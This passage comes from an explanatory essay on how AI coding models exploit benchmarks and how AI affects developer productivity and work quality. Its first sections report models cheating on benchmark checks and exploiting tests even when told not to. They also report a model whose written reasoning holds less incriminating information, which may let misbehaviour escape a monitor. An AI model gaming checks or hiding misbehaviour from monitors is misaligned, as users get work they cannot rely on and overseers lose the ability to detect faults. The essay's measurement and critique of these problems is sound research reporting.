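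METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of ability. Counting a cheating run as a failure gives no credit for a result the user can't rely on, but it may underrate what the model could have done without cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, agents solved almost as many tasks after the shortcuts were removed. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models.

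METR also notes that the prompt or the task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report because it contained confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What developers report about newer models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared models on the standard and stricter versions of a coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% on the standard version and 82.0% on the stricter one. Cursor concludes that newer models exploit benchmarks far more than older ones, although OpenAI's models did not show the same increase.

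Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor says the standard score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes, and it no longer treats that score as reliable. The result is more believable because Cursor has little reason to invent one that makes its own product look bad.

Anthropic has reported an improvement. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's account of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave models tasks with no honest solution and counted how often they exploited the checks:

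| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to exploit | Computer use | Computer use, told not to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview exploited the checks less often and responded better to instructions. As with ImpossibleBench, the rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. The flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't measure how often the model games tests. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be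 because misbehaviour became harder to detect. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Benchmark exploits matter to an employer only if the work suffers. METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is one of the few studies that measured working time directly. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

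The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

This result shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide to productivity, even among experts judging their own work. A company that selected tools by asking developers whether they felt faster would have chosen a tool that slowed them down. But the trial doesn't show that anyone had optimised the tools for that feeling. The developers may have spent more time writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes than they realised.

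METR's later results are more favourable to AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true saving was larger. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to particular developers using early 2025 tools and is a poor estimate for current tools.

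### More code and fewer releases

Studies of whole projects can track what happens after a task is finished. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted.

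The pattern is consistent with fast early work making later changes harder, as in the experiments where agents extended their own code. The study's statistical analysis also links the extra warnings and complexity to the later slowdown. However, the projects chose when to adopt Cursor. A team might adopt it for a burst of new features, which would add code and complexity with any tool, and development would slow when the burst ended. The comparison with similar projects reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

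Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Much of the additional code may have been of little use, but a bottleneck elsewhere in the release process would produce almost the same numbers. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and planning, testing and approval take as long as before. The total time falls to 2/3 + 1/(3 × 2.8), or 79% of what it was, so a team can make about 27% more releases, even if all the additional code is good.

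### Reports that colleagues have to repair

Outside programming, most of the evidence is self-reported. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, popularised the word "workslop" in a September 2025 article for *Harvard Business Review*. They use it for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case.

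The survey's wording makes these figures hard to interpret. It asked about work that recipients believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, poor in quality or apparently made with too little effort. Recipients could be wrong about whether AI wrote it. The question also combines AI authorship with bad quality, so the survey doesn't show whether AI-written work is worse than the hurried memos people wrote before. Recipients estimated the two hours from memory and were probably annoyed, which could have biased their estimates.

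The survey suggests that many employees have received polished work that they then had to repair. But their answers can't show whether the model or the sender was at fault.

Vendors' figures on bugs and outages have the same difficulty, and the vendors also have a commercial interest in the results. CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, examined 470 open-source changes in 2025 and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in changes written with AI as in those written by people. Its own product identified the issues, and developers don't always disclose using AI. Surveys that ask managers whether AI code has caused an outage are even weaker evidence, because a manager may know that AI wrote the faulty code without knowing whether a person would have made the same mistake.

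### When output doubles and reversals do not rise

If AI-assisted code often looked good enough to pass review but then failed, we would expect developers to undo more of it. In a study of software development published in July 2026, He and colleagues looked for this increase. Output rose to 2.09 times its baseline, but the *merge rate*, the share of proposed changes that a project accepts, stayed flat. The *revert rate*, the share of accepted changes that developers later undo, also stayed flat.

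That the revert rate did not rise is important evidence against the idea that AI-assisted programming commonly produces impressive work that soon breaks. If careless reviewers had kept the merge rate steady by letting through many more serious faults, developers should have reverted more changes. Unlike a survey answer, a revert also records what developers did after using the code.

Repair work can grow even when the rate of undone changes stays the same. If a team accepts 1,000 changes a month and undoes 2% of them, it undoes 20. If it accepts 2,090 and the rate holds, it undoes about 42. The average change is no less reliable, but whoever handles the failures has about twice as many to fix.

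Revert rates also miss some kinds of failure. Developers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, particularly when later code already depends on it. They are also unlikely to revert a function just because it is long and hard to modify. The flat rate is therefore strongest as evidence against claims of frequent, serious and quickly noticed failures. It is less relevant to the rising complexity found in the Cursor study, which could make maintenance more expensive for years without causing any reverts.
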